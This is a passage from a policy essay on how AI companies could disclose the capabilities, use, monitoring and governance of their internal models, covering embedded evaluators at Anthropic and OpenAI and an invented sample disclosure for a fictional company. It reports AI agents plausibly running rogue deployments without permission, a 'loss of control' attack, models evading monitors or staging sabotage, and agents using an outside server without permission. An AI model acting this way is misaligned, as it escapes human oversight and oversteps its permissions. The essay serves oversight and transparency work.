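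Secrecy also concentrates knowledge. Officials who received figures from every company would know which companies were ahead, and could use that knowledge when awarding contracts or deciding whom to investigate. If they announced that the data showed nothing to worry about, voters could not check the claim. Kokotajlo's fear that a president and a secret AI project would protect each other depends on this kind of arrangement.

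Telling more than one branch of government would help. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Zvi supports the idea, hoping it would get lawmakers METR's full report. They could then question the company without relying on the executive branch for information. But they might have to do so in private, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

An independent evaluator could also see the evidence in confidence and publish its conclusions. In its progress report covering March to June 2026, METR announced that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. The public learned about a serious risk without needing each company's data.

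The November assessment of Anthropic shows how confidential access can fail. The redactions left little for someone who doubted METR's estimate to examine, and METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Confidential access works better if the company can remove methods and security details but not scores, growth rates or reasons for uncertainty, because readers need these most and publishing them does the company the least harm.

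## What to disclose, to whom and when

A rule that lets a company keep its methods secret but not its scores must still specify which facts the company reports, what triggers a report and who receives it.

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 items to disclose, in four categories. Their list covers every model that does what they call privileged tasks, such as writing research code, generating training data or testing other models. This includes models that customers can use, so a company couldn't stop reporting on a model by releasing it. The list doesn't cover a finished model that nobody uses, although someone could still steal it.

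### The four categories

Under capabilities, a company would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, for example whether one is a fine-tuned version of another. It would describe where the internal models are clearly stronger, such as in hacking, and give their scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research. It would also report how much of its computing power for running models internally goes to these models, as a share of the total. Outsiders could use this to judge how risky the models are and how quickly they are improving.

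Long agent tests are expensive to run, and competitors could also use the disclosed information. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the models' family tree to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay. They would also replace exact computing figures with normalised ones, so that a company could say its internal use had grown 1.6-fold in a year without revealing how many chips it had.

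The usage category covers what the models do, how long they typically work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The pipeline is the software and data that produce the company's next models, so an error or sabotage there can affect all of them. Companies may not want to reveal new ways of using AI, or to admit that their agents work largely unsupervised. Charnock and colleagues would let them publish general descriptions and give the details to trusted evaluators. A regulator might still dislike what it learned, but Charnock and colleagues argue that finding a risky practice early also benefits the company.

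For safety mitigations, a company would describe how it monitors its models, how it has tried to defeat that monitoring, and how the models score on tests of misalignment. Outside experts could then spot weaknesses that staff had missed. But a detailed description of a monitor could help an intruder, or a misaligned model, get around it. Companies can usually describe alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour, without creating this danger. For safeguards that catch violations, Charnock and colleagues would send the details only to trusted recipients, over secure channels.

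Governance covers who can use the models, which uses the company forbids, what warning signs it watches for and how it would respond to them. It also covers how staff can report problems and how often the company reviews its rules. For example, Anthropic ran 24 hours of alignment testing before making Mythos Preview widely available to staff. The main risk of disclosing these details is embarrassment. Keeping reviews confidential reduces that risk but also removes some of the pressure to improve.

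Charnock and colleagues would have companies disclose four things first: the behaviour they monitor and their planned responses, how their internal models' capabilities differ from those of their public ones, their safety mitigations, and the share of pipeline changes that experts review. This list is sensible for preventing accidents but poor for detecting an intelligence explosion. Only the comparison with public models concerns capability, and a company could reduce it to a vague sentence about better coding. The list omits benchmark scores, which could reveal an acceleration if companies published them regularly.

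The share of changes that experts review also needs to be reported with the total number of changes. Suppose experts review 400 of 500 changes a month, and a year later they review 1,000 of 4,000. The share has fallen from 80 to 25 per cent even though experts are reviewing more than twice as many changes. The number of changes that no expert reads each month has risen from 100 to 3,000.

### What should prompt a report

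Since a model can do harm before release, reports have to come earlier, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case for outside tests. Each of the earlier triggers has its own weakness:

| Trigger | How a company could avoid it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | Describe months of real use as testing | Later improvements to the same model, and harm that happens during tests |
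| A score above the company's previous best | Test with a basic harness or a small budget | Skills the benchmark doesn't cover, or gains on one that models have already mastered |
| A crossed danger threshold | Argue that uncertain evidence falls short of it | Fast progress below the threshold, or beyond it |
| A fixed date | Start using a stronger model just after reporting | Anything that begins and ends between reports |

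Thresholds are especially easy to dispute when the company judges its own case, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's August report showed.

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to enforce, but it works badly when progress is fast. Suppose the length of task that a company's best model can complete doubles every three months, from 10 hours on 31 March to 20 hours on 30 June. The company reports quarterly and takes a month to prepare each report. On 30 April the public learns the March figure of 10 hours, which remains the latest public figure until 30 July. By then the company's best model can complete tasks of about 25 hours.

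Monthly reports with a week's preparation would reduce the largest error from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.3. They would also help detect an acceleration, which takes at least five scores. Five quarterly scores span a year, during which the task length would grow 16-fold even without an acceleration.

Charnock and colleagues propose that a company report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The report's depth would depend on how much capability or risk had grown, so an uneventful quarter would need only a brief update. They leave the definition of "significantly" to later work but mention a proposal by Delaney and colleagues, who would require a new report when a change undermines the company's published safety case. The company would still have to judge whether its own safety case had failed, and it has an obvious incentive to conclude that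 the case still holds.

A short notice with a deadline would be harder to argue about. Within a few days of first giving a model research work, the company would tell a regulator that the model existed and what it was doing. The same rule could apply to tests that involve hundreds of agents, since the Hugging Face attack resulted from a test. The company would report the model's scores within a few weeks. After that, it would report again once the model had gained a set number of points since the last report, or after 90 days if it had not.

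### Who should receive it

The public can press for new laws, and academics can point out mistakes in a published figure, but neither can inspect the model.

A regulator can investigate and go to court. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. National-security agencies are better placed than regulators to judge a model's hacking abilities and to warn the operators of power grids or hospitals, but they may also want the model for themselves, and they can tell the public very little. Both regulators and security agencies depend heavily on what the company tells them.

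Evaluators who work inside the company can check its claims against logs and rerun its tests, but they can't order it to do anything. They would be more useful if a regulator received their unredacted findings. The regulator could then act on independently checked evidence without holding every model's data itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that his pledge was for "employee-like access".

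Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, including holding no equity in the company under review, among the things an evaluator needs.

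In the same announcement, on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much broader access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

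These terms are a clear improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto its publication or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic also had broader redaction rights for METR's November assessment.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The terms for two of them are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

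| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints and data, and employees OpenAI has approved | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests and records |
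| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence | A report that OpenAI can ask to redact, with no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

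The restriction on Transluce most affects what the public can learn about unreleased models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could learn that an internal model deceives its users, while the public report covers only released models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which access requests OpenAI turned down, and acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like". It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

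METR will start its work at OpenAI with misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR and OpenAI also intend to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work. He welcomes all four appointments but doesn't think they fulfil Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

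None of the four OpenAI projects is designed to measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. They could reveal a dangerous model without showing whether the pace of progress had doubled. OpenAI could address this by giving one assessor the kinds of data METR used at Anthropic.

Even generous access may not be enough to review so much material. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than people's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this as a weakness of the investigation and argues that a company shouldn't control so much of its own assessment. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic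 compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the legal authority that bank inspectors have.

### Employees who raise concerns

Employees can tell evaluators which records to ask for. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them. Anyone who suspected a manager of hiding test results would probably stay silent. Assessors can ask OpenAI to approve more people, but asking for a particular employee could reveal who had complained.

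In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A law could support this by protecting anyone who works with the models, including contractors, whatever their job. It would let them contact a regulator, a legislative committee or an embedded evaluator without telling the company, and override confidentiality agreements for those conversations. California's and New York's laws offer much less protection.

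The same protection is harder to justify for leaks to journalists, because an employee might expose a method or a security flaw along with the danger. But people turn to journalists when official channels fail them, so requiring a regulator to answer each report within, say, 30 days would give employees less reason to leak.

### The AI 2040 transparency plan

The AI 2040 transparency plan would make almost all AI research public. It is part of a proposed agreement in which the United States and China limit the pace of AI development and verify each other's compliance. Companies would keep their data centres but divide them into inference centres, which would run approved models for customers, and research centres, where both governments would have auditors and monitoring devices. Any work that could produce a new model would have to happen in the research centres.

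Each research centre would sort its information into three databases:

- A secret database for model weights, the models' internal activity, and some training data and settings. Nobody could read it directly.
- An internal database for everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People on site could read it, and anyone outside could request material from it.
- A public database that records everything going in or out, including those requests and the answers.

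Anyone could also buy computing time in a research centre and run experiments on unfinished models. Outside scientists could therefore check a company's safety case instead of relying on a summary. The plan is also meant to weaken the incentive to race. A company would gain little from a risky new algorithm, such as one that made a model's reasoning unreadable, if its competitors could copy it immediately.

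To protect the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At one byte per parameter, a thief using the whole connection would need 32 days to send a model the size of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Hiding the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would take almost nine years. The limit still allows about 86 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for code and research papers. These figures are encouraging, but they cover only this route. The weights also have to travel to the inference centres, and both ends would need security strong enough to stop a hostile state.

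The plan accepts that algorithms would leak to secret projects. Its very rough guesses are that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, and 47 per cent if researchers worked inside a security boundary and auditors published redacted reports. Confining researchers to the site might reduce this to 14 per cent. If these guesses are right, using the security boundary and redacted reports without confinement gives up much of the public scrutiny to keep only another fifth of the progress secret. But the guesses come from people who say they are not security experts, and a secret project might need only the most valuable fifth of the progress.

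A company or country acting alone can't feasibly be fully open because, as McCandlish objects, this would help its rivals. The plan's only solution is to limit everyone's progress at once. According to the plan itself, the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose it. Customers' agents also make it harder to divide data centres, since a model that writes ordinary software can also write training code.

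The moderate option is much closer to what already exists. METR's team at Anthropic works inside the company and publishes with redactions, but it has no government auditors and cannot confirm that it has seen every training run. Separate research centres would make this easier to confirm, even without full openness, because inspectors would have fewer places to look.

### A specimen disclosure

The following example shows how a company could divide a report between the public and confidential recipients. **The company (Marram AI), the model (Marram-7) and all the figures are invented.**

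| Item | Public summary | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | First research use on 1 March 2027; published on 15 March | Notice to the regulator on 3 March; full report on 15 March |
| Model | Unreleased, with no release planned; relation to public models withheld until 15 May | Exact checkpoint, training computation, and a new pretraining run as its origin |
| Capability | 178 on a capabilities index, give or take 2; the company's best released model scores 170 | Every benchmark result, including failed and repeated runs |
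| Test conditions | Staff's usual harness; $200 per task; one attempt; safeguards off; cheating counted as failure | Harness code, transcripts, and scores at other budgets |
| Pace | Best internal score up 24 points in the past year, after 15 the year before | Estimated contributions of computing power, data, algorithms and AI |
| Use | Coding, experiments and training data; agents typically work for three hours without steering | The parts of the training pipeline involved, and the longest unsupervised runs |
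| Effect on research | Staff randomly given the new model worked 1.2 times as fast as those with the old one (95% interval 1.0 to 1.5) | Results by team and type of task |
| Human review | Experts reviewed 1,000 of 4,000 pipeline changes last month | Defects they found, and defects they missed |
| Monitoring | Caught 91 of 100 staged sabotage attempts | How the other nine succeeded (regulator and evaluator only) |
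| Hacking | Stronger than any model the company has released | Test details to security agencies; software flaws to the affected makers |
| Access | About 400 staff; no model may change its own weights | Staff roles, and how the company protects the weights |
| Incidents | One: agents used an outside server without permission, with no known harm | Full logs and a timeline |
| Independent check | An embedded evaluator reran the index tests and got 177; it disputes one of the company's two redactions | The evaluator's complete findings |
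| Not tested | Whether the model recognises tests | Why not, and when the company will test it |
| Next report | By 13 June, or sooner if the score rises three points above 178 | The same, plus immediate notice of serious incidents |

A reader could work out from the public column that the model is about four months ahead of the company's best released one, since an eight-point lead is four months of progress at 24 points a year. The pace has clearly risen, but two annual figures can't show whether it is still rising. Rivals would learn this too, but not which methods to copy.
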